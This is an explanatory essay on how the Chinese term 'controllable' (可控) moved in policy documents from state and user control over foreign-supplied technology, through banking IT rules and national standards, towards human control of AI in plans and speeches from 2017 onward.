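# What "controllable" (可控) means in Chinese AI policy, from state control of technology to human control of AI

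## The word "controllable" and the phrases it appears in

*Kekong* (可控) is an adjective used in Chinese technology policy and usually translated as "controllable". In the 2010s, Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and government officials used it mainly for hardware, software and networks, and since 2017 they have also called for "controllable" artificial intelligence (AI). Xi Jinping, the Party's General Secretary and China's president, uses the word, as do ministries, internet regulators and technical standards committees. They do not always mean the same thing by it. A controllable system may be one that no foreign supplier can cut off, one whose output the authorities can supervise, or one that its human operators can stop.

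### An adjective without a controller

可 (*ke*) means "can" or "can be" and 控 (*kong*) means "control", so the compound means "can be controlled". As with the English "controllable", a speaker can call a system 可控 without saying who controls it.

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, promises users of the digital yuan "controllable anonymity" (可控匿名). DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), a glossary from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, explains that a central authority controls the anonymity, not the individual, though an English reader could easily assume that users do. Someone who opens a wallet with only a phone number can spend up to 2,000 yuan at a time, and must provide more identifying information to spend more. If even a small payment looks like fraud, the bank can refer it to the police, who can get the owner's name from the phone company. The bank's English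 white paper translates the term as "managed anonymity", which DigiChina considers a less direct rendering of the Chinese.

To tell which meaning of *kekong* a text intends, a reader therefore has to work out who controls, what they control, and what danger they are guarding against. For the digital yuan, the controllers are the central bank and the police, the thing controlled is the identity of users, and the danger is crimes such as money laundering and tax evasion. According to Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021), Xi has argued that China should adopt foreign technology only if it is "controllable". Here the controller is China, the thing controlled is imported equipment, and the danger is what foreigners might do through it. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies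 (MERICS) calls controllability a constant theme of Chinese AI policy and adds that "control" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

### The set phrases

Officials seldom use *kekong* alone. It comes in fixed combinations, and two related expressions share the character 控.

| Chinese | Word for word | Usual English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*) | safe or secure, can be controlled | secure and controllable |
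| 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*) | self-directed, can be controlled | independent and controllable |
| 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan, kekao, kekong*) | safe or secure, can be relied on, can be controlled | safe, reliable and controllable |
| 失控 (*shikong*) | lose control | loss of control |
| 处于人类控制之下 (*chuyu renlei kongzhi zhi xia*) | be placed beneath humanity's control | under human control |

DigiChina explains "secure and controllable" and "independent and controllable" together, as descriptions of systems that behave as expected and without outside interference. An engineer could test whether a system behaves as expected, but outside interference is a concern about other people, often other governments. When Chinese regulators revised their rules for cybersecurity reviews, they replaced "secure and controllable" in the 2019 draft with "supply chain security" in the final 2020 version, which suggests that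 they had outside interference in mind.

"Independent and controllable" emphasizes self-reliance. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline of Chinese AI policy, records Xi using the phrase in April 2025 to call for a wholly domestic ecosystem of AI hardware and software, while the United States and its allies were restricting exports to China.

"Under human control" is the only phrase in the table that includes a controller, 人类 (humanity). It doesn't specify which humans, so the controller could be an operator, a company or a government. "Loss of control" doesn't specify who loses control or what they lose control of. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, used the phrase in two ways in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the committee warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons,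 which terrorists might then acquire through AI, and also discussed humans losing control of advanced AI systems.

Writers often use several of these phrases together. Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote of the same framework that AI must remain safe, reliable and controllable, that it must not threaten human survival, and that it must stay under human control. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported his remarks in English. For Hong, all three requirements concern a single danger. The meaning is less clear in a Chinese white paper on arms control, summarised by the newsletter AI Safety in China. The white paper calls for weapons to stay under human control and also for "safe, reliable and controllable" military uses of AI. Here "controllable" could either repeat the point about human control or add a further requirement, such as software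 that an enemy cannot tamper with.

### One word for safety and security

*Anquan* (安全), which stands next to *kekong* in two of the phrases above, is also hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". Translators at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, define safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm, and choose between the words case by case. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* uses both, with "safety" in the title and "safety and security risks" in the body.

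The choice can change what a sentence is about. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that when Party officials spoke of *anquan* in AI, they used to mean mostly ideological security, political stability and content control. Over the year or so before the interview, he had begun to see them use it for catastrophic risks, closer to what Western researchers call AI safety.

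Often only the surrounding text shows which meaning is intended. In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee issued a major policy decision at its Third Plenum, one of the full meetings it holds between Party Congresses. One clause called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, points out that the clause appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological risks, while AI-generated content comes up in a different section. Sheehan concludes that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters. That seems right but incomplete. The clause also directly follows a call for stronger cybersecurity, and the official explainer published with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not AI systems escaping control.

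### Why the exact words matter

This matters because Chinese officials choose their words carefully. Party leaders announce policy in set formulations known as *tifa* (提法), and lower officials repeat these word for word. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025), a study for the RAND Corporation, describes the process. Leaders and their drafting teams argue over a formulation in internal channels and publish it when they have agreed. Officials then show their support by repeating it, a practice called *biaotai* (表态). If they stay silent or use a rival phrase, the policy may be in trouble.

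A change of one word can therefore mark a change of policy. In 2013 the Party changed its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive". Wang explains that the new word was meant to exclude excessive state interference. The Sinologist Michael Schoenhals recorded a saying of Chinese bureaucrats that a formulation off by a millimetre puts the theory wrong by a thousand kilometres. Robert Barnett quotes it in an essay reprinted in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*.

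Officials will not necessarily do what the formulation promises. Parton (2022), in *China watching in the 'New Era'*, a practical guide to reading Party documents, treats the same 2013 declaration on markets as a cautionary example, arguing that a Leninist party will not give up control of the economy. Brødsgaard (1994), in a review of Schoenhals's *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics*, questioned whether leaders use these polished phrases among themselves or mainly in public.

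The importance of a formulation depends on where it stands in the Party's main documents and how widely officials take it up afterwards. Word counts help little in judging this. Many analysts writing in English noticed that *anquan* occurs 91 times in the report to the 2022 Party Congress, up from 54 in the 2017 report, and some concluded that security had gained on other priorities, an inference Wang rejects.

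Wang's method detects changes in wording, but Chinese leaders have kept the formula "safe, reliable and controllable" for years. If the meaning of *kekong* has changed in that time, the evidence has to come from the phrases that drafters put beside it, the part of the document where they put it, and the measures that follow.

### Who writes what

The weight of a phrase also depends on who issued it. The table runs from the most authoritative kind of document to the least.

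| Kind of document | Who issues it | Force | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party reports and decisions | Party Congress, Central Committee | Settled policy of the whole leadership | Third Plenum decision, 2024 |
| Leaders' speeches | Xi and other Politburo members | Strong guidance from one leader | Xi at the World AI Conference, 2026 |
| National plans | State Council | Goals for ministries and provinces | New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 |
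| Departmental rules | Ministries, Cyberspace Administration | Binding on companies | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| Advisory norms | Expert committees under ministries | Not binding | Ethical norms for AI, 2021 |
| Technical standards and frameworks | TC260 and similar committees | Mostly guidance, with great practical effect | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 |

Snape's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* calls the report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, arguably the most important Party document. The report's authority comes from its drafting process, in which a committee works for about a year and takes in several thousand suggestions for revision.

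The authority of speeches is harder to judge. A speech by Xi is excellent evidence of what he thinks, but somewhat weaker evidence of what the Party has decided. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* (2012) reported that the Chinese system treats individual leaders' statements as less authoritative than documents approved by committee. That was before Xi came to power, and he has since gathered far more authority; Party officials now check new documents for agreement with his speeches. But one of Wang's cases suggests that the old ranking still holds to some degree. In 2014 Xi began to argue that national security should rank equally with economic development, but the Central Committee's 2015 plenum and the five-year plan that followed still put development first. The leadership did not adopt an agreed phrase, the "integrated approach to development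 and security", until 2020. References to it in Chinese newspapers rose from 40 in 2019 to 1,594 in 2021.

Many of Xi's remarks on AI come from study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's body of about two dozen top leaders. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, an outside expert leads a discussion at these sessions, and the choice of topic can signal what the leadership considers important. Outsiders normally see only a readout, the summary that state media publish afterwards.

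The state ranks below the Party leadership. The Politburo and its Standing Committee play the central role in high policy, according to the Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*, while Party commissions and the State Council, China's cabinet, do most of the implementation. Lasar (2025), in *Pekingology*, a university lecture on Chinese legal documents, explains who issues the main types of document and which ones are formally law. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its standing committee passes laws; the State Council issues administrative regulations; and ministries issue departmental rules. Plans set goals but do not create legal duties. Notices and "opinions" are not formally law either, though in practice officials treat them as if they were.

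The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party's main internet regulator, is the most active rule-maker for AI. It often acts with other agencies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it issued the rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, with two ministries and the broadcasting regulator. The Ministry of Science and Technology has worked more through advice, and its expert committee wrote the ethical norms of 2021. TC260 writes standards, frameworks and practice guides. Morrison Foerster describes the practice guides as help with implementation, not binding regulation.

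Low-ranking documents are important because they explain what engineers have to do to make AI "controllable" in more detail than speeches do. The Third Plenum gave AI safety a single clause. A Chinese standard for generative AI, which CSET has translated, lists more than 30 specific risks, from algorithmic bias to the way a chatbot answers questions about China's political system. It also includes a security assessment of the supply chain for the model's hardware. Companies use such standards to learn how they must test a model to comply with the CAC's rules.

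Analysts who have followed "controllable" through these documents report that its meaning has shifted from the Chinese state's control over technology towards human control over machines. Sheehan reads the leaders' older formula as a call for national security and sovereign control, and finds the first official hint of concern about frontier AI safety in the ministry's 2021 norms, which include a call to keep AI under human control. Sheehan notes that Xi endorsed this principle in 2023. Arcesati, in DigiChina, treats Xi's explicit warning in July 2026 about loss of control of AI as a further new step.

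## Controllable technology as protection from foreign suppliers, 2014–2018

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from American internet companies. Chinese banks relied heavily on foreign hardware and software at the time. *Securing China’s banking IT* (2015), a client note from the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, says PRISM made the Chinese government "painfully aware" that outsiders could access the banks' information. The firm thought this was at least part of the reason regulators told banks in 2014 to buy "secure and controllable" (安全可控) technology.

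A supplier can harm its customers by building a back door (a hidden way in) into a product and using it to read their data or interfere with their machines. It can also stop selling, repairing or updating the product, by choice or on its government's orders. Snowden's documents were about spying, so they supported the fear of back doors but were not evidence that anyone planned to cut off supplies to China. Chinese regulators nevertheless wrote rules against both dangers.

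The government also had economic motives. In *Regulatory Barriers to Digital Trade in China, and Costs to US Firms*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Sacks (2015) called the government's security concerns genuine but also cited Xi's ambition to make Chinese technology companies more competitive. The two aims are hard to separate because a rule that keeps out a risky foreign product also creates demand for a Chinese one.

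The policy behind "independent and controllable" (自主可控), that China should be able to do without foreign suppliers, predates the Snowden disclosures. In 2007 the Ministry of Public Security introduced the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which ranks computer networks from 1 to 5 by their importance to national security. According to CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, products for networks at level 3 or above had to contain Chinese intellectual property and pass tests in government laboratories, and the rules banned foreign encryption. A 2010 certification scheme required foreign companies to submit the intellectual property in their security products to the government. Sacks told the commission that Beijing had retreated from such policies before, but that now the direction came from Xi himself. In February 2014 Xi became chair of a new Party leading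 group on cybersecurity, replacing one that the premier had chaired.

### What banks and their suppliers had to do

The China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) issued Document 39 on 3 September 2014, together with the state planning commission and the science and industry ministries. The document set a goal that about 75% of the information technology in Chinese banks be "secure and controllable" by 2019. Document 317, which the CBRC and the industry ministry issued on 26 December, contained the detailed requirements for the first year. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, noted early in 2015 that these requirements were not yet public.

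Document 39 defines "secure and controllable" technology as technology that meets banks' needs for information security and whose technology, outsourcing and supply-chain risks are controllable. This is partly circular, since it uses 可控 to explain 可控, but the list of risks helps. KPMG's *网络安全变革及对中国银行业的影响* (2015), a guide for banks, explains each of them:

- Technology risk covers faults and operational problems in the bank's own systems. The bank must be able to identify, monitor and control them, and suppliers must give it the knowledge and tools to do so.
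- Outsourcing risk is the danger that a bank which hands work to contractors loses its own technical skill, suffers interruptions or leaks information.
- Supply-chain risk is the danger that a supplier's deliveries stop, or that intellectual property restrictions get in the way, so that the bank can't obtain repairs or upgrades and its systems stop running.

On this account, the bank is the controller, and it controls its exposure to the people who sell and service its machines. The CBRC also used the stronger phrase, 自主可控. According to KPMG's list of the policy's objectives, this applied to "important information systems", such as those that process accounts or serve customers, while information technology in general was to be 安全可控. In the English edition, *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015), the general objective is that technology should be "within the control of management",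 but the Chinese wording does not mention management.

From 2015 each bank had to raise its share of secure and controllable technology by at least 15% a year, presumably meaning percentage points, since five such increases add up to 75. Each bank also had to spend at least 5% of its yearly technology budget on research into such systems. An appendix to Document 317 divided the banks' hardware, software and services into 10 categories and 68 subcategories, each with its own requirements.

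A supplier's duties depended on the subcategory. King & Wood Mallesons' *China Banking IT regulation tightened up* (2015) lists the duties that worried clients most. For certain products, the supplier had to file the source code, the human-readable text of a program, with the CBRC. Chinese citizens or institutions had to own or control the intellectual property in some products. Suppliers generally had to set up research and service centres in China. They also had to show that their supply-chain risks were controllable, which the firm thought might mean making or buying more in China.

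Some of these requirements fit the stated dangers better than others. Inspectors who have the source code can look for back doors, but if it is filed with the CBRC, the regulator learns about the product and the bank may not. A service centre in China speeds up repairs, but it would not help much if the parent company stopped sending parts. Chinese ownership of the intellectual property prevents a foreign company from withdrawing a licence, but it does not keep out intruders. It also gives business to Chinese firms, so it is the requirement where security and industrial policy are hardest to tell apart.

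The regulator wanted banks to replace network devices, storage and smaller servers first, in 2015, because mature alternatives existed. For operating systems, databases and mainframes (the large central computers on which banks process transactions), the banks' task that year was mainly research. KPMG saw the main obstacle as closed-source mainframes, whose workings the banks could not study and whose faults they could not quickly fix. It advised gradually replacing them with clusters of x86 servers running open-source software. Because x86 is an American processor design, a bank that followed this advice would still depend on American technology, but it could buy the servers from many companies and read the software's source code.

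Banks had only until 15 March 2015 to submit plans and until the end of that year to complete a disaster recovery plan based on secure and controllable technology. The CBRC was to assess banks and suppliers every year. King & Wood Mallesons advised banks to have suppliers promise compliance in their contracts and to consider ending contracts with those that could not comply. The rules also seemed to apply to foreign banks in China.

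### The trade dispute and the suspension of April 2015

Foreign suppliers feared that they would have to choose between their trade secrets and the Chinese market. Filing source code might also have violated US export restrictions. According to Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China’s Banking Opinions* (2015), the US Trade Representative suggested in a yearly review of telecommunications trade that the rules might conflict with China's obligations under four World Trade Organization agreements, covering technical barriers, goods, services and investment measures.

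On 13 April 2015, 31 trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan, along with the International Chamber of Commerce's digital economy commission, wrote to Xi's leading group. In the letter, published by the United States Council for International Business (USCIB, 2015), they objected that the rules discriminated against foreign products and that the authorities had drawn them up without proper consultation. They pointed to language about developing "strategic emerging industries" as a sign that security was not the only purpose. They also argued that banks have every reason to protect themselves and should choose their own technology, and that excluding some products would make Chinese networks less secure. They asked for a written suspension of the rules and a public consultation.

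The associations represented companies that stood to lose sales, so their claim that the rules would weaken Chinese security needs support from other sources. Sacks reported that Chinese companies had also told regulators that local suppliers lagged behind in security and that favoring them would expose Chinese networks to new risks. Eric Xu, then rotating chief executive of Huawei, said in April 2015 that limiting competition would stifle innovation. His criticism is more telling than the associations' because the lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons expected Huawei to be among the companies that gained from the rules.

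Chinese officials had already made some concessions. On 12 February the CBRC issued a clarification of Document 317, stating that the source code requirement was negotiable, that suppliers of bundled software only had to prove that it came from a lawful source or that they held the rights, and that banks did not necessarily have to consider a product's nationality. A foreign company could qualify if it shared core technology and took part in joint development. However, KPMG also records that banks had to tell the CBRC who made their equipment and which countries those makers came from.

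In April, the CBRC and the industry ministry suspended Document 317 pending revision and further comment, according to *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*, a notice from USITO, an association of American technology companies. Their order to banks and local regulators was dated 13 April, the same day as the associations' letter, so that letter can hardly have caused the suspension, though months of earlier lobbying may have. Three days later, Zhao Zeliang, head of network security at the Cyberspace Administration of China, told USITO and other foreign associations that parts of the document were out of line with China's national principles and positions. He added that the government would still require the CBRC to improve security in the banks.

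Zhao did not say which parts he meant. USITO's notice mentions only Document 317, so Document 39 and its 75% target apparently stayed in place. In June Sacks told the commission that the rules had not been abandoned and that the government would probably return to them.

It is hard to say how much the suspension changed. King & Wood Mallesons reported that orders from Chinese banks to the large foreign suppliers had apparently fallen significantly in 2014, before the detailed rules could have had much effect. After the suspension, according to CSIS, banks and other companies kept asking suppliers whether they were "secure and controllable", although nobody had told them exactly what the phrase meant. Chinese suppliers began to use it in their advertising. Officials wrote it into plans and rules for other sectors, including medical devices, and in later years applied it to AI chips and factory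 controllers. Sacks expected foreign companies to lose business more slowly than many feared, because banking systems are complicated and Chinese replacements were not yet good enough. Both accounts can be right, since banks can change their purchasing preferences much faster than they can replace their mainframes.

### "Controllable" and "trustworthy" in the laws of 2015 and 2016

China's legislature put the phrase into law soon after the suspension. Article 25 of the National Security Law, adopted on 1 July 2015, commits the state to "achieve" (实现) 安全可控 for core network and information technology, critical infrastructure, and "information systems and data in important fields". The article covers much more than the computers in banks. It gives the task to the state (国家), whereas Document 39 made the bank responsible for controlling its risks. The article does not define 安全可控 or set a target.

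In the Cybersecurity Law, adopted in November 2016, the legislature used "trustworthy" (可信) instead of "controllable". One article requires the central and provincial governments to promote "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信) network products and services. The phrase remains in Article 17 of the law as amended in 2025, which is translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The new word was easier for foreign companies to accept because a supplier can try to earn trust by passing tests or opening its products to inspection, while "controllable" suggests that the user should have power over the product whether or not the supplier is honest.

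But the legislators kept the protections that "controllable" had stood for. Under Article 24 of the amended law, suppliers may not install malicious programs, and they must tell users and the authorities about security flaws. They must also provide security maintenance for as long as regulations or contracts require. The ban on malicious programs covers back doors, and the maintenance duty covers one way a supplier could cut users off, though a Chinese court could do little if a foreign government forbade the supplier to continue.

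The older word stayed in use too. The Cybersecurity Law also provided a basis for security reviews of network products, and the trade associations had complained in 2015 that the planned reviews would stress "security and controllability". The experts who wrote the law's accompanying technical standards kept using 安全可控.

### How assessors score a product

The national standard GB/T 36630-2018 contains a method for scoring how "secure and controllable" a product is. The authorities issued it on 17 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 April 2019. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, was in charge of it. The standard's five parts cover general principles, processors, operating systems, office suites and general-purpose computers. GB/T marks a recommended standard, so companies have to follow it only if a regulation, a public buyer or a customer requires it.

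The concept rests on three user rights, which the general part of the standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), sets out as follows.

| Right of the user | What the supplier must not do |
|---|---|
| Control over data | Obtain the user's data without authorization |
| Control over the product | Operate or manipulate the product over the network without authorization |
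| Choice of product | Exploit the user's dependence, for example by refusing reasonable security support, forcing updates or maliciously cutting off supply |

This account is much clearer than the one in Document 39. The user is meant to control its own data, equipment and purchases, and the danger is the supplier. None of the three rights contains the word "foreign", so a Chinese company that secretly copied its customers' files would violate the first right just as an American one would.

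An assessment starts when a user applies for one. The assessors ask the supplier for samples, documents and evidence, check that these are sufficient, and form a team, with outside experts if necessary. They then settle the method and timetable, carry out the assessment on site, and analyse the results. Some products have "priority" criteria, which the assessors check first. A product that fails one of these scores zero, and the assessment ends. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.2-2018* (2018) requires the supplier of a processor to lawfully own the relevant intellectual property or have the lawful use of it. A processor scores zero if a court has found that it infringes someone's rights and the supplier has not remedied the infringement.

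Operating systems have no priority criterion. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.3-2018* (2018) lists eight general indicators for them. Suppose a Chinese bank asks for an assessment of an American company's closed-source server operating system, and the company has a support office in Shanghai. The last column below contains rough guesses about how this imaginary product would do, not real scores.

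| Indicator | What assessors consider | The American system |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency of design and implementation | How openly the supplier shows how the product works | Poor, unless the company discloses design documents or code |
| Reproducibility | Whether the supplier can reproduce and explain the design process | Good, if the company is willing to show its evidence |
| Ability to develop key technology | The supplier's own command of the core technology | Good |
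| Adaptability to the security ecosystem | How well the product fits with other security products | Depends on support for products used in China |
| Continuity of supply | Product supply, core team, management of deliveries | Doubtful, if Washington could block sales |
| Supply-chain support | Controllable core components, traceability, stability | Mixed |
| Service support | Prompt, proper and lasting service | Good while the Shanghai office stays open |
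| Data handling | Rules for data from collection to destruction | Depends on what the system sends back to the company |

The American company would do well on some indicators that a Chinese competitor might find difficult. A Chinese firm would not get full marks simply for being Chinese. If it repackages open-source software written mostly by others, it can show its code to anyone, but it may not be able to explain every design decision or develop the core of the system by itself.

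CSIS examined the scheme in 2018 and called the scoring vague and highly subjective. To show that a product is reproducible, suppliers of processors, operating systems and office suites must "completely reproduce the full process of product design" and explain the critical technology. Earlier drafts also required them to submit source code. Industry sources told CSIS that TC260 had removed this requirement from the final texts, but CSIS thought that a company might still need to hand over code to get a high score. The scheme has no official pass mark, so each customer decides what score is good enough. The European Chamber's *Submission of Comments to TC260 on Secure & Controllable Standards* (2016) records that foreign companies asked for clarification of the status of these "recommended" standards while the drafts were open for comment in December 2016.

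### Security or national origin

GB/T 36630 measures controllability, which is supposed to contribute to security, rather than security itself. The parts on processors, operating systems and computers exclude a product's security functions and performance, and refer the reader to other standards for these. An operating system full of programming errors could score well if its maker were open about the design and certain to go on supplying it. Keeping the design secret could give even an excellent system a bad score. The standard's official English title reflects this focus by using "controllability evaluation index for security" instead of "secure and controllable".

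The test for "secure and controllable" products also does not formally depend on national origin. In 2014 the CBRC wanted the intellectual property in certain products to have Chinese owners, but a processor company now needs only a lawful right to use it, which a foreign licence could provide. The state had a separate procedure for origin, in which the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (中国信息安全测评中心) assessed whether products were "independent and original" (自主原创), as described in its *信息技术产品自主原创测评业务白皮书* (2017). There would have been little need for this procedure if "secure and controllable" had simply meant "Chinese".

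CSIS nevertheless called "secure and controllable" and its variants "code words" for favouring local companies, and some of the criteria support this. Assessors consider whether economic or political factors might influence the supplier's core team and products. They also consider the supplier's reputation, which is not clearly defined, and whether its encryption complies with Chinese rules. Chinese companies are likely to do better on all of these. They also helped to write the standard. The processor makers Loongson, Phytium and Zhaoxin helped draft the part on processors, along with the National University of Defense Technology, and Huawei, Lenovo and Inspur worked on the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 36630.5-2018* (2018), on computers. TC260 had admitted foreign members since 2016, but some of them told CSIS that it accepted their comments only when they did not interfere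 with its plans.

CSIS goes too far, though, in dismissing the whole idea as based on a false belief that geography matters for security. The criticism is largely right about back doors, since a careless or dishonest Chinese supplier can leave one too, and inspecting the product is a better safeguard than asking where its maker is based. But geography matters a great deal if the worry is that supply will be cut off, because a government can order companies under its jurisdiction to stop selling. A Chinese bank with that worry has a reason to ask about a supplier's nationality even if it has no wish to help Chinese industry.

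The standard therefore mainly measures how much a user depends on its supplier. It includes national origin as one source of that dependence, and buyers can give it as much weight as they like when they set their own pass marks. They can also build national origin into technical requirements. A later government purchasing standard, *操作系统政府采购需求标准* (2023), requires operating systems to be compatible with several processor designs, including the Chinese LoongArch and SW64 as well as x86 and ARM, and lets purchasers specify which ones they need. A public office can thus ask for software that runs on Chinese processors without specifying the nationality of the company that wrote it.

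By 2018 companies were using the phrase for AI. That May, Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, called "security and controllability" the highest principle of AI research and development. CSIS took this as promotion of Baidu's technology in a market where buyers had learned to prefer local products. That is plausible, but the same Chinese words could also describe AI that is safe and people can control.

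## Control of the AI stack in the plans of 2017 and after

China's State Council called for controllable AI in its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, ten months before Robin Li did. The plan's goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The word 可控 occurs three times in the Chinese text, each time together with 安全 ("safe" or "secure"). The phrase 自主可控 ("independent and controllable") does not occur, although the banking regulator was using it by 2015.

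The omission is surprising because the plan shows considerable concern about foreign technology. It admits that China was well behind developed countries in core algorithms, high-end chips, key equipment and software, and it calls for China to gain a first-mover advantage. If "controllable" had simply meant "Chinese", the word could have appeared in these passages, but the plan uses it elsewhere, mostly where it discusses what AI might do to society.

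### "Controllable" in the plan of 2017

The State Council does not name a controller in any of the three passages, so the last column of the table gives the most likely one.

| Part of the plan | Chinese phrase | What should be controllable | Danger mentioned | Likeliest controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening survey | 安全、可靠、可控发展 | How AI develops | Harm to jobs, ethics, privacy and international norms | The government |
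| General approach | 应用上安全可控 | Uses of AI | None | Unclear |
| Supervision | 规制在安全可控范围内 | How AI develops | Effects on jobs, later on social ethics | Regulators |

The 2017 plan's opening survey contains a phrase that Chinese leaders have repeated ever since. The survey describes AI as a disruptive technology that may change the structure of employment, upset law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. China must therefore minimise the risks and ensure "the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", as translated in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). (The translation renders 社会伦理, "social ethics", as "social theories", which makes the moral concern harder to see.) "Controllable" here describes the development of AI, which an engineer could not test in a single system. The phrase better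 fits a government steering an industry, and the paragraph does not mention suppliers, back doors or imported equipment.

The plan's preceding paragraph presents AI as an instrument of control. The State Council expected AI to detect changes in what groups of people think and feel, and to play an irreplaceable part in keeping society stable. A few lines later, it listed social stability among the things AI would affect. A government that plans to monitor society with AI has an obvious interest in controlling the technology, so "controllable" probably refers partly to state authority at home. But the harms listed in the paragraph that uses the word mostly fall on ordinary people, who may lose their jobs or privacy.

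The passage on China's general approach is the most ambiguous. The State Council wanted China to be ahead in theory, to hold the commanding heights in technology, and to have applications that were 安全可控. DigiChina's translation switches here from "safe" to "secure", which makes the phrase sound like the banking rules, and a Chinese official who remembered those rules might well have thought of foreign back doors. But the drafters covered competition with other countries under theory and technology, and asked for controllability only in applications, where the public encounters AI. Someone worried about imported chips would more likely have asked for controllable technology.

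The passage on supervision comes with instruments, so its meaning is clearer. Regulators were to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, and to keep AI's development "within a safe and controllable range". The State Council wanted them to:

- supervise the whole process, from the design of algorithms to products and their use, and hold designers to account;
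- punish companies for misusing data, invading privacy or violating ethics;
- develop tests for the complexity, risk, uncertainty and explainability of AI systems;
- build testing platforms and promote safety certification.

The passage begins with research on how AI affects national security and state secrets, so the drafters were also thinking about security in the older sense. But they planned to deal with it by supervising AI, wherever it came from, and did not propose favoring Chinese products in this part of the plan.

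The plan comes closest to the idea of machines escaping control in a sentence on international cooperation, which calls for joint research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化) and safety supervision. The plan does not explain the term. 异化 is also the Chinese word for alienation in Marx's sense, in which the things people make come to dominate them, so the term may refer to rebellious machines. The sentence does not use 可控, and the plan treats the matter as a research topic for many countries, without setting out any measures to address it.

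The word 自主, the first half of "independent and controllable", is also the ordinary Chinese word for autonomy in machines. The State Council used it dozens of times in this sense, as in "autonomous unmanned systems" (自主无人系统). In one sentence, however, it used the word to refer to the country, calling for "China's own" (我国自主) platform for self-driving vehicles. Readers of Chinese AI documents therefore have to check whether 自主 means national self-reliance or machine autonomy.

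### Self-reliance in other words

The State Council dealt with dependence on foreign technology in its chapters on research and industry. It called for breakthroughs in graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and for operating systems, databases and development tools made for AI. It linked this work to existing national programmes for high-end chips, basic software and chip-making equipment. It also wanted an open-source platform with a unified computing framework, so that Chinese software, hardware and cloud services would work together.

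In 2017 the government wanted Chinese alternatives but expected foreign partners to help produce them. The same plan encouraged foreign AI companies to open research centres in China, offered help to Chinese companies that wanted to buy firms abroad, and made open-source sharing a basic principle.

Xi used the phrase missing from the July plan, 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), five months later, when he spoke about the data on which AI depends. At a Politburo study session on 8 December 2017, he called for China to build an "independent and controllable industrial chain, value chain and eco-system of big data", as Xinhua (2017) translated it. China Daily printed the sentence in both languages, with 自主可控 in the Chinese. Xi had just spoken of breakthroughs in core technology, so he meant China's control of an industry. The phrase was evidently in use at the highest level, which makes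 it more likely that the State Council's drafters meant something else by "controllable" in July. However, different offices write in different ways, and one comparison is not proof.

### The Politburo session of October 2018

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held a study session on AI. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the advisory committee for the 2017 plan, gave the lecture, and Xi then spoke. According to the readout in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), Xi used the formula once, in a sentence where he also asked officials to analyse and prevent potential risks and to safeguard "the interests of the people and national security". Directly afterwards he called for research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems, and for laws and moral principles to deal with them.

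Xi wanted AI itself to be "secure, reliable, and controllable", whereas the State Council had asked for AI's development to have these qualities. His wording makes controllability sound more like a property of a machine, but he did not describe how a machine might get out of control, and the dangers he gave were very general. His wording, too, omits who would control AI. Since he was speaking to the Party's top leaders about what officials had to do, he most likely meant the Party and the government.

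Much earlier in the speech, in a passage on research and innovation, Xi told his colleagues to ensure that critical and core AI technologies were "firmly grasped in our own hands". This is the self-reliance that 自主可控 stands for, but remarks on training, industry, health care, smart cities and public security separate it from the formula. If position is a guide to meaning, the formula concerns governing society, while the sentence about core technologies concerns competition abroad.

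Reporters at the time did not separate the two kinds of control in the readout. *Develop and control*, in the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post (SCMP), summarized the speech as a call for China to "develop, control and use" AI, and stressed keeping a firm grasp on core technologies. The summary is fair to the speech as a whole, which came in the first year of the trade war between China and the United States, but English readers would see only one kind of control in it.

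### Sheehan's reading

In Sheehan's view, the context of the leaders' formula pointed to national security and "sovereign control over AI" rather than the technical safety of AI systems. "Sovereign control" could mean that China does not depend on foreigners, or that the Chinese state has authority over AI within its borders. Sheehan does not distinguish the two in the article, and the evidence for them differs.

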